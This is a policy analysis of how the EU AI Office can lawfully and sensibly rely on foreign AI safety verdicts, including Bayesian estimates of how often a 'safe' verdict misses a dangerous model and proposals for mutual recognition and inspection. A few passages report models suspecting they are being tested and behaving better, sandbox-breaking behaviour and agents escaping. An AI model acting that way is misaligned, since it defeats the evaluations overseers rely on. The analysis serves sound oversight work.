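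*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The implementing regulation supports this, because it lets the Commission urgently keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have infringed the Act. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act, so a court may have to settle the question. If the lawyers are right that the Office cannot evaluate models before release, it must rely on volunteered information or a foreign assessment during the period when UK AISI has done much of its most useful work.

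On 6 November the Office, still trying to establish basic facts, sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, a power to demand documents could not have given the Office a complete list of incidents.

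The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission used all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to build the EU's capacity to verify companies' test results. In the groups' view, the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Office can review the evidence a developer provides but has not shown that it can produce its own.

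### Why Britain was served first

heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic publicly justified the restrictions on Mythos by citing the danger of misuse. That danger was the same in London and Brussels, so it does not explain why one got the model months before the other.

Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and the EU does not, but this does not seem to explain why UK AISI had better access to American models than the EU AI Office. UK AISI got its models through agreements with developers, and Britain's membership did not get it Mythos 5.1. Techzine reports that NATO also joined Project Glasswing, though most NATO members are outside the Five Eyes. The partnership would matter more if the Office wanted Mythos's results on classified American tests, but in the spring of 2026 the Office did not have the model itself.

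The Office's short record explains more of the delay in April. By then UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. Anthropic had already used British findings to improve its safeguards, so it could expect giving access to be useful again. Only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the Office had struggled to hire specialists at EU salaries. It also had no enforcement powers yet, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on the European market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that this was why the EU had been sidelined.

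Fear of leaks probably lengthened the summer's negotiations. A source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to work out a framework for "secure access" (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). ENISA serves 27 governments, so many people could reasonably ask to see the results. The Commission's legal powers may add to this worry. If the Office demanded the weights with logging switched off, the developer could not watch for theft itself and would have to trust the Commission to notice it.

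Companies may also hesitate to give evidence to a body that can fine them. If UK AISI finds a serious weakness, the developer gets a chance to fix it and faces no penalty, whereas the same finding by the Office could start a case. Anthropic's choice of ENISA fits this explanation and Glasswing's purpose of helping defenders equally well. OpenAI addressed its offer to the Commission itself, which suggests that this concern does not always deter companies. No developer has publicly given it as a reason, and none has much incentive to do so.

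American policy clearly caused some of the delay after 12 June, first through the export order and then because Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington on foreign partners. But it cannot explain the delay in April and May, and no published evidence shows American officials objecting to the Office in particular.

The Office's lack of a testing record and legal powers therefore seems to best explain the delay in the spring, while security terms and American policy seem to best explain the delay in the summer. Of these causes, only American policy has much to do with national security, and even that policy controlled who could use a model more than who could see the evidence about it. The next delay may have other causes. The Office now has its legal powers, but threatening to take a model off the European market would achieve little if the American government had already barred the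 developer from offering it there.

### What the Office's agreements let it exchange

In November 2024 the Commission signed an administrative arrangement with Singapore's digital ministry, as reported in EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*. The arrangement allows the Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute to exchange information, test models together and develop common tools and benchmarks. It is not a treaty, and neither side has to accept the other's findings. Earlier that year, the Office and the American institute agreed to a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and technological trends, but the dialogue did not cover unpublished results on particular models.

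The EU AI Office has no publicly known equivalent agreement with Britain. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examined how the Office and UK AISI might work together, on a scale from full collaboration to separation, and found that their mandates and functions overlap. A simple agreement could resemble Britain's pact with Australia, under which the two countries' institutes share research findings and information on frontier AI capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

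Britain and the EU cooperate on other digital rules. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the Commission have had an arrangement on online platforms since May 2024, with plans for joint training, expert dialogues and studies (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026)). Both are regulators with laws to enforce. An AI agreement would have to be between a regulator and a technical institute, and Article 78 makes it unclear whether the regulator could send the institute a company's confidential file.

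### Relying on a British or American verdict

If UK AISI told the Office that a new American model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, but could not share the tests, the Office could lawfully take this into account when deciding which models to examine first. The Act does not require it to evaluate every model, and a decision not to examine a particular model imposes nothing on a company that would entitle it to demand reasons. An American verdict that a model is not a "covered frontier model" would help less, since it concerns only cyberattack. The Office also has to consider the risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, including weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

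If UK AISI warned the Office that a model was dangerous, the Office could also use that warning to justify asking the developer for documents under Article 91 or beginning its own evaluation. It would have to state a purpose but would not yet have to prove anything.

To fine a company or withdraw a model from the market, however, the Commission must give reasons, and the company has the right to answer the case against it. The EU's courts have already ruled on a measure based on another body's secret evidence. The Commission had frozen the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Abdullah Kadi, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. It had the committee's summary of reasons but not the evidence behind it. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the measure. The Court held that an authority does not have to reveal every secret to the person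 concerned, but must be able to support at least one sufficient reason with evidence, and that judges will decide only on the material they have seen.

A foreign institute's conclusion would probably fail this test if it came without the supporting evidence. Supplying the full evidence would also create difficulties, because the implementing regulation gives the accused company extensive access to the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read every document without redactions, under strict conditions. If UK AISI supplied a transcript of a successful attack on an OpenAI model, experts hired by OpenAI might read it. The regulation also treats anyone who supplies documents voluntarily as having agreed to such access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and the right of access does not cover confidential papers of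 "other competent authorities". It is unclear whether that phrase includes a British or American institute.

The American or British government could show a classified test report to cleared Commission officials, because the EU has had agreements on protecting classified information with the United States since 2007 and with Britain since 2021. Neither agreement obliges a government to send anything, and the sender keeps control over further use. The officials might therefore be convinced that a model was dangerous but unable to say so in a decision. They could still use what they had learned to design their own test and base the decision on its results.

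The law thus makes it easier for the Office to act on a foreign all-clear than on a foreign warning. This is backwards for safety, because the developer's lawyers would challenge a false warning, but a false all-clear benefits the developer, and nobody else is likely to know enough to challenge it. The Office should therefore ask for more detail behind favourable verdicts than the law requires it to.

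### An EU finding in London and Washington

Foreign governments could assess a European decision against a developer more easily than the NSA's designations. The decision would state its reasons, even if the Commission removed trade secrets from the public version. The developer's experts would have read the file with a strong incentive to find mistakes, and a court could review the decision. A British official who never saw the evidence could therefore have some confidence in it. She could have much less confidence in a decision to close a case, because nobody would have had the same incentive to challenge it.

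The British government would probably use a European finding informally. No British statute would give it legal effect, and UK AISI would want to repeat the important tests if it had access to the model. British testers know something of how the Office works because it helped to run the network's joint cyber tests in 2025. But the Office has not yet published an evaluation that they could compare with theirs.

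Washington is much less likely to accept an assessment from the AI Office. The NSA uses its own classified test to judge models' cyber abilities, and the American government has increasingly treated European technology rules as grounds for a trade dispute. A finding that an American company had broken the AI Act might therefore start an argument about tariffs before American officials had considered the technical evidence. That risk would remain even if the Office published every test, so secrecy is a minor obstacle to American acceptance.

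Sharing facts about incidents may be a better place to start than seeking American acceptance of the Office's judgements of models. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states are also investigating the labs, and an agent that escapes in one country can do damage in another. American investigators might therefore want the Office's facts about a break-in long before their government is ready to accept its judgement of a model. The Commission renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, expected working with the new Congress to take time.

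## What a safety verdict reveals, and what it is worth without the evidence

The EU AI Office can lawfully act on a British all-clear without seeing the tests behind it. Whether the Office should do so depends on how often those tests would miss a dangerous model, which a bare verdict doesn't show. UK AISI's April 2026 report on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much testers can publish about dangerous subjects. So does Anthropic's September system card (a developer's account of a new model's tests and safeguards) for Mythos 5.1, the model that Britain did not get before release.

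### The British report on Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. For the second, the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

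The institute also disclosed that each attempt on a network could use up to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving at that limit, so the institute expected better results with more tokens. Readers can therefore infer that the scores probably understate what the model can do.

Mythos Preview failed on another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents the systems that control industrial equipment. The institute warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was poor at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested a month later, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. An energy regulator who had received only the verdict "cannot complete an attack on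 industrial systems" in April would have been poorly prepared for the May result, because only the report explained why the failure was weak evidence.

The gain on The Last Ones could be due to chance. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. A regulator can calculate these ranges only because the institute reported the number of attempts.

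The institute did not publish the challenges, its prompts or the model's commands, and did not specify which safeguards were on. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, since the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

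A foreign regulator could use this to warn hospitals and small firms that run outdated software, for example, and to ask the institute for a test on a defended network. A rival developer could build a similar network, which the institute describes further in a separate paper, and compare its own model's results. It would also learn that using more tokens makes an attack more effective. Readers drew that conclusion within days. Willison (2026), a software developer, relayed Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must now use more tokens to find flaws than attackers use to exploit them. But the report does not explain how Anthropic gave its model this ability, which a rival would most want to know.

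### The biological and chemical findings on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with a basic technical background. A model meets the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2.

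The card gives scores alongside the levels that Anthropic considers notable. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the notable level of 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus without alerting the companies that synthesise them. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this test measures whether the designs would work and intends to drop it, so the result is less reassuring than it would sound by itself.

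The CB-2 verdict depends more on people's judgement. Experts in biology and chemistry used a version of the model with its safeguards removed and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers also recorded calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, doses that turned out to be guesses, and few new ideas.

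In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

| | UK AISI on Mythos Preview | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 |
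|---|---|---|
| Given in detail | Success rates, numbers of attempts, token budgets, comparisons with other models | Wording of the thresholds, rating scales, scores on named tests |
| Summarised | Design of the simulated networks | Experts' comments, tools used in testing |
| Left out | Challenges, prompts, commands, state of the safeguards | Dangerous tasks, transcripts, content of the weapons scenarios |

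A rival learns from the card that the model is strong at reviewing literature and planning logistics and weak at original ideas. A malicious user learns roughly which mistakes to expect, although finding them still takes expertise. The disagreement between the chemists is valuable to a foreign regulator, who could not have learned from "below CB-2" alone that the chemical part of the verdict rests on a few people who saw the model very differently.

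The wording of CB-2 had also changed since the spring. In the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. It acknowledged that many models already gave such help on a very literal reading, and expected to revise the text. In June, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. The new wording is probably better, since testers can ask experts whether a model matches a specialist. But a government that received only the verdicts would have seen "below CB-2" in April,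 June and September without knowing that the wording had changed.

Even a long card may not explain how the developer reached its verdict from the results. In November Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. A foreign regulator needs the answer more than he does, because it may have to explain to its own public why it accepted the verdict.

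### The chance that a "safe" model is dangerous

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before testing a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that the tests clear 95% of safe models. The value of a "safe" verdict then depends on what share of dangerous models the tests catch.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The tests clear 760 of the safe ones. If they catch 90% of the dangerous models, they miss 20, so 20 of the 780 models with a "safe" verdict (2.6%) are dangerous. If they catch only 50%, they miss 100, so 100 of the 860 models with a "safe" verdict (11.6%) are dangerous.

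The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous given "safe") = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s]

Here p is the chance, before testing, that a model is dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and s is the share of safe models that they clear.

The recognising state sees the same verdict, "safe", whether the remaining risk is 2.6% or 11.6%. If it considers the two catch rates equally likely, it should estimate the risk at 7.3%. That estimate is too high for a careful institute and too low for a careless one, which gives a careful institute a good reason to show its methods.

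The catch rate affects the reliability of a warning much less than that of a favourable verdict. With the same numbers, a "dangerous" verdict is right 82% of the time if the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, and 71% of the time if they catch half. This is another reason to ask for more detail behind favourable verdicts than behind warnings, at least when the tests rarely raise false alarms.

A second opinion helps less when both institutes make the same mistakes. If two institutes each catch half of the dangerous models and make unrelated mistakes, a second "safe" verdict lowers the risk from 11.6% to 6.5%. If both use the same weak elicitation and miss the same models, the second verdict barely lowers the risk. A government has to know something about both institutes' methods to tell which situation it is in.

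Nobody knows the real catch rate for frontier models, but the evidence file contains clues to it, including how the testers count refusals. On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biologists that refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model answered 78.3% of questions correctly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, just under OpenAI's indicative mark of 80% for High capability. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may hide what a model knows. That score was 85.0%, so whether the model was above or below the mark on this test depended on how refusals were counted.

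Another clue is how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the catch rate falls even if the testers do everything else well.

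### What bare verdicts give away

If a government published only verdicts, a model's abilities would stay partly secret, but anyone who knew the threshold could still work out a limit on what the model can do. For example, "CB-1 but not CB-2" means that Mythos 5.1 was judged able to help a science graduate with a known weapon, but not to replace a leading specialist on a new one.

A safety verdict reveals more about a model's capabilities when it compares the model with another. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and concluded from this that Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. A reader who never sees a score still learns how the two models rank on those evaluations.

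A series of verdicts also shows roughly when a developer's models crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer's March model is below the threshold and its May model is above it. A rival then knows to within two months when the developer reached that level. If the developer also publishes benchmark scores, the rival can see roughly which scores correspond to the threshold and estimate how far its own models are from it.

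Something like this happened with biological risk in 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out in May that Claude Opus 4 had reached its lower weapons threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. A rival could conclude that two leading developers had come close to similar levels within about two months of each other. It could date the crossings only approximately, because Anthropic acted while still uncertain and OpenAI said only that it would "treat" its launch as High.

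Published scores also reveal how fast AI is progressing. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. A rival state can use these estimates for planning, but a foreign regulator also needs them because they suggest that a cyber verdict may be out of date within months.

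An institute that wants to keep alarming results secret must sometimes withhold reassuring ones too. If it published every reassuring result and withheld every alarming one, readers would soon treat a missing report as a warning. UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models it tested with the Americans in 2024, so readers could not tell whether the findings for either model were alarming.

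A secret threshold, such as the American one for cyberattack, reduces what a rival can learn from a safety verdict, because neither the rival nor a foreign regulator can tell what "below the threshold" means. Leaking information to a rival matters most when a developer keeps the model for its own use.

### Three arguments that a model is safe

A developer can claim that its model cannot cause a given harm, that it could but the safeguards prevent it, or that it could but only trusted users have access. Anthropic makes all three claims about a single underlying model. It says that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a leading weapons specialist. It relies on safeguards to stop Fable 5.1 from helping a novice with a known weapon, and it gives Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted users.

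| Argument | Main evidence | Capability detail a reader needs | What the claim itself reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Failed attempts by skilled testers | A great deal, including the elicitation | An upper limit on the ability |
| It can, but safeguards hold | Attacks on the safeguards and their results | Some, to judge whether the filters cover the right subjects | That the ability exists |
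| It can, but access is restricted | Vetting rules, user records, security against theft | Very little | That the ability exists and the model is worth stealing |

The first argument, that the model lacks a dangerous capability, is the hardest to separate from capability details. Its evidence is that the model failed the testers' tasks, but the model may have failed only because they didn't draw out its full ability. A reader therefore has to know how the testers worked and how close the model came to succeeding. New elicitation methods can also overturn the argument without any change to the model.

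A tester can count how often safeguards block dangerous requests without finding out whether the blocked answers would have worked. The developer can share that count freely, although the list of subjects the filters cover and any working jailbreaks are sensitive. But tests of the public product may miss gaps elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms where people rated its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated about 133 million exchanges. A regulator that accepted "the safeguards hold" based on jailbreak tests would not have known about this. It could have asked for a list of every route to the model and which filters run on each,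 which reveals nothing about weapons.

For restricted access, the evidence is mostly administrative. An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind-6 must show OpenAI a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who can log in. An ordinary auditor could check this without knowing biology. The remaining secrets are customers' names and the details of the protection against theft. A foreign government may still disagree with the developer about whom to trust, or find that its own laboratories and cyber-defenders are excluded, as Britain's were when Mythos 5.1 came out.

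The last two arguments both concede that the model has the capability. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first such pair, that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". It has kept the arrangement since, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The concession does a company little harm and may even help it sell the restricted version, but it would do more harm to a government that wants to hide how well a model attacks networks.

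Openly conceding that a model is dangerous is often worthwhile for a developer that wants a foreign regulator to recognize its safety assessment. The regulator can then ask about filters and access, and the developer can answer most of those questions without explaining how to make a weapon. If the developer insists that the model is harmless, the regulator has to examine the most secret part of the file or take the developer's word for it.

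### Which parts of an evaluation rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask what rivals such as the United States and China could safely work on together. They consider four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They think it is harder to cooperate on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on common protocols and methods for verifying claims, but they do not advise against trying.

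They think the risk of cooperating on evaluations depends on the subject and the type of work. Rivals could jointly test whether models produce false or biased content without revealing anything about weapons or power grids. They could also study how to make tests more reliable, for example by dealing with contamination, and share general testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect. Writing a benchmark together carries limited risk of sabotage, but joint testing carries more because each side may have to give the other access to its models and test systems.

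Elicitation methods are sensitive because a technique that helps testers measure a model's abilities can also improve them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This raised performance on many tasks, so testers use it to assess what a model can do, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A state that shares its best methods for eliciting cyber abilities may therefore be helping the recipient improve those abilities. A precise test of a dangerous ability carries a similar risk, because anyone trying to build a model with that ability can use the score to measure progress.

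This complicates recognition, because the catch rate in the invented example depends heavily on elicitation. The recognising state most needs to see the elicitation part of the file, which is also the part the assessing state has the best reason to keep from rivals. Allies have less to fear from each other, and the paper's risk ratings are judgements, not measurements of what past cooperation leaked. Even so, an ally that receives a technique may pass it on or lose it to spies.

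Testers can disclose their effort without disclosing their technique, as UK AISI did when it reported ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Readers learn how long the testers tried but not how good their technique was. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which uncovers something new about a model, from verification, which checks a claim that both sides already know. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. A recognising state could ask for a similarly limited check of one narrow claim, such as the number of attempts, and cryptographic methods may help it do so without seeing the tasks.

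They also cite a case in which rivals shared a safeguard. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An explanation of how a filter or a vetting scheme works might be shared in the same way, but the evidence that a model cannot design a weapon probably could not.

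### Publishing the evidence or withholding it

Those who favour publication can point to mistakes that outside readers find. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, where the company argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, a judgement it could not have made from the conclusion alone.

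A trusted reviewer who sees the unpublished evidence may be a better check on a safety verdict than publication. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and described what the company had removed from the public one. This is an alternative to publication for a single company and a reviewer it already knows, but it helps a foreign government only if that government trusts the reviewer. Publication lets the government choose its own reviewer.

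Publication also protects honest developers against suspicion. When Anthropic declared Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, sceptics accused it of exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled the public evidence to find out whether the model was a large advance, and Willison thought that UK AISI's report supported Anthropic's claims. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, argues that independent assessment gives decision-makers more reliable information. Foreign governments often lack access to the secret evidence, and some will get only what the public gets, so publication matters even if, as someone who prefers secrecy could argue, governments need this information more than the public does.

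The best reason for withholding tasks, correct answers and transcripts of successful attacks is that people could misuse them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of experts, the hours they spent or how far they disagreed. Anthropic published much of this information for Mythos 5.1 without explaining how to cause harm.

Testers may also withhold test material to prevent contamination, but they can still describe the method. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asks a model to predict the results of biological experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model cannot have read them. OpenAI described the design without printing the results, and a foreign institute could repeat the method with unpublished results of its own.

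Competition is a weaker reason to withhold assessment details once the developer has advertised the model's abilities. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. A competitor can learn far more about the model from that figure than it would from the number of chemists who tested it.

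## Proposals for relying on a verdict with limited disclosure

A foreign regulator told that a model is "below the threshold" needs some reason to think the tests would have caught a dangerous one. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to provide that reason without disclosing all the evidence. The proposals differ mainly in who sees the secret part. None is yet in full use for frontier AI, though American and European drug regulators have relied on each other in a similar way since 2017.

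### Sorting information by the harm a leak would do

Thurnherr considers what the British and American institutes could share with the other members of the international network. For each kind of information, she asks whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. She proposes that the institutes share the information by default if both answers are no. If either is a clear yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide everything else case by case.

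| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from setting up an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Test results shared after a model's release, detailed evaluation methods, capability forecasts, unfinished research |
| "High Trust" | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

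Under this scheme, every member would learn how the two institutes plan to test. To judge a particular verdict, a member also needs the detailed methods and the results. It would get those only if the sender agreed, and probably after the model's release, which is too late for a regulator who has to decide before the model goes on sale. By 2026 UK AISI was publishing some "Gray Area" material, such as the scores and token budgets for Mythos Preview, so the line between the categories has moved a little.

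Thurnherr expects openness to build trust by showing that the two countries take responsibility for the companies on their territory. That would be evidence of good intentions, but not of their testers' competence.

Other members might discover that a verdict is false by running the shared software on the public version of the model and getting very different scores. This check works only if they don't all test in the same way. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and wants several institutes to scrutinise some methods independently.

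The sender decides what to share in its own interest, which is a problem for a recognising state. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to withhold an embarrassing result, which may be the one its partners most need. Thurnherr's list would be a good minimum for any agreement but a weak basis for accepting verdicts.

### Membership tiers and mutual recognition

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed tiers of membership in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the network first met in November 2024. Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, would see selected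 material and have no vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could join particular projects as observers. China might join as an associate, or individual Chinese institutions as observers.

Adan and colleagues would probably share methods for testing national security risks only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence, so some core members would not see them. That would create a smaller circle inside the core, as SOG-IS is inside the Common Criteria arrangement. The EU would presumably be in the core but outside the smaller circle.

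They also advised against giving the whole network access to models before release. In their view, the information is too sensitive to share widely, and developers would rather keep their separate agreements with individual institutes. The network also cannot make a company comply. They did not propose that members accept each other's verdicts.

*Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI website, suggests that a model that one member had tested could gain credibility across the network, which would spare developers the cost of repeated tests. The article also recommends a permanent secretariat, which could rotate among members, stay in one country or belong to a body such as the OECD. If the secretariat kept the list of accepted evaluations, other members might suspect a host country of favouring its own companies.

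Under this design, a country would earn trust by building an institute and protecting what it receives. Neither text describes how members would check whether an institute tests well, or how one member would challenge another's verdict.

The article recommends that institutes specialise, but warns that relying too much on partners in critical areas could be very damaging, because a political shift or a diplomatic quarrel might end the cooperation. In September 2026, a request from Washington reportedly interrupted Britain's early access to some American models. If Australia had closed its own cyber testing because Britain did it so well, it would have had no substitute during those weeks.

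Mutual recognition saves money because members can skip repeat tests, but those tests are how they would notice a false verdict. A second member could repeat a random sample of assessments, perhaps one in ten, which would keep some of the savings and some of the protection. But only the small circle of members with access to classified material could repeat the classified assessments, so a country like Kenya would be accepting verdicts about weapons without the right to see the methods behind them.

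### Inspecting the institute instead of the model

In a third design, foreign peers examine a testing institute every few years and then accept its verdicts without seeing the evidence for each one. Accreditation bodies and the Common Criteria members already work like this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a much more ambitious version, in which an international agency checks each state's whole system of frontier AI regulation. A state without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks such institutions may take years or decades to build, but expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of institutes.

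There is some political interest in such a body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. A few institutes could start inspecting each other much sooner, without a treaty. The EU AI Office, UK AISI and Australia have already run joint cyber tests.

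The inspectors would watch the institute's staff work on sample tasks written for the visit, or on tasks the institute no longer uses. A cyber task becomes obsolete once software makers have fixed the flaw it depends on. A biological task may stay dangerous however old it is, and an old nuclear task would still contain Restricted Data. Inspectors would therefore see realistic work on cyberattacks, less on biology and almost none on nuclear weapons.

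The inspectors could measure how well the institute finds dangerous abilities by bringing several models, training hidden abilities into some of them and asking the institute to find these. If it finds ten out of ten, its catch rate is probably at least 74%, because an institute with a lower rate would find all ten less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). It would need to find 29 out of 29 to show a catch rate of at least 90% with the same confidence.

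The recognising state can use these figures in Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a model with a "safe" verdict is to be dangerous. If, as before, one untested model in five is dangerous and the tests clear 95% of safe models, that chance is 6.4% at a catch rate of 74% and 2.6% at a catch rate of 90%. This would give the state an estimate it now lacks, although preparing 29 models would be expensive, and testers may find a planted ability easier or harder to detect than one that arose by itself.

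The inspectors would not see the individual verdicts, so a false one would have to be discovered in some other way. Another country might test the public version of the model and get a different result, or someone might use the model to cause harm. The institute might also discover its own mistake later, with better elicitation. An agreement should require the institute to tell its partners when it revises a verdict, and should let them inspect it again if a verdict proves false.

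This design relies on an inspection, which describes an institute at only one moment, and the American institute has changed quickly. It hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days, the Associated Press reported. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute also became acting director. In August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. European inspectors impressed by the institute in the spring would have known little about it by the autumn. An agreement could make a change of leadership, funding or reporting lines grounds for a new inspection.

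An institute could also pass every trial with planted abilities and still give in to pressure in the one case that matters to a large company. CAISI is only part of the American system, since the NSA assesses cyberattack abilities and seems very unlikely to let foreign inspectors watch.

### Evaluators inside the developer

A recognising state could also place its own people where the evidence is held. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that Anthropic made this commitment only days after it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. She writes that either decision may have been made in good faith, but she objects to relying on good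 faith in place of regulators.

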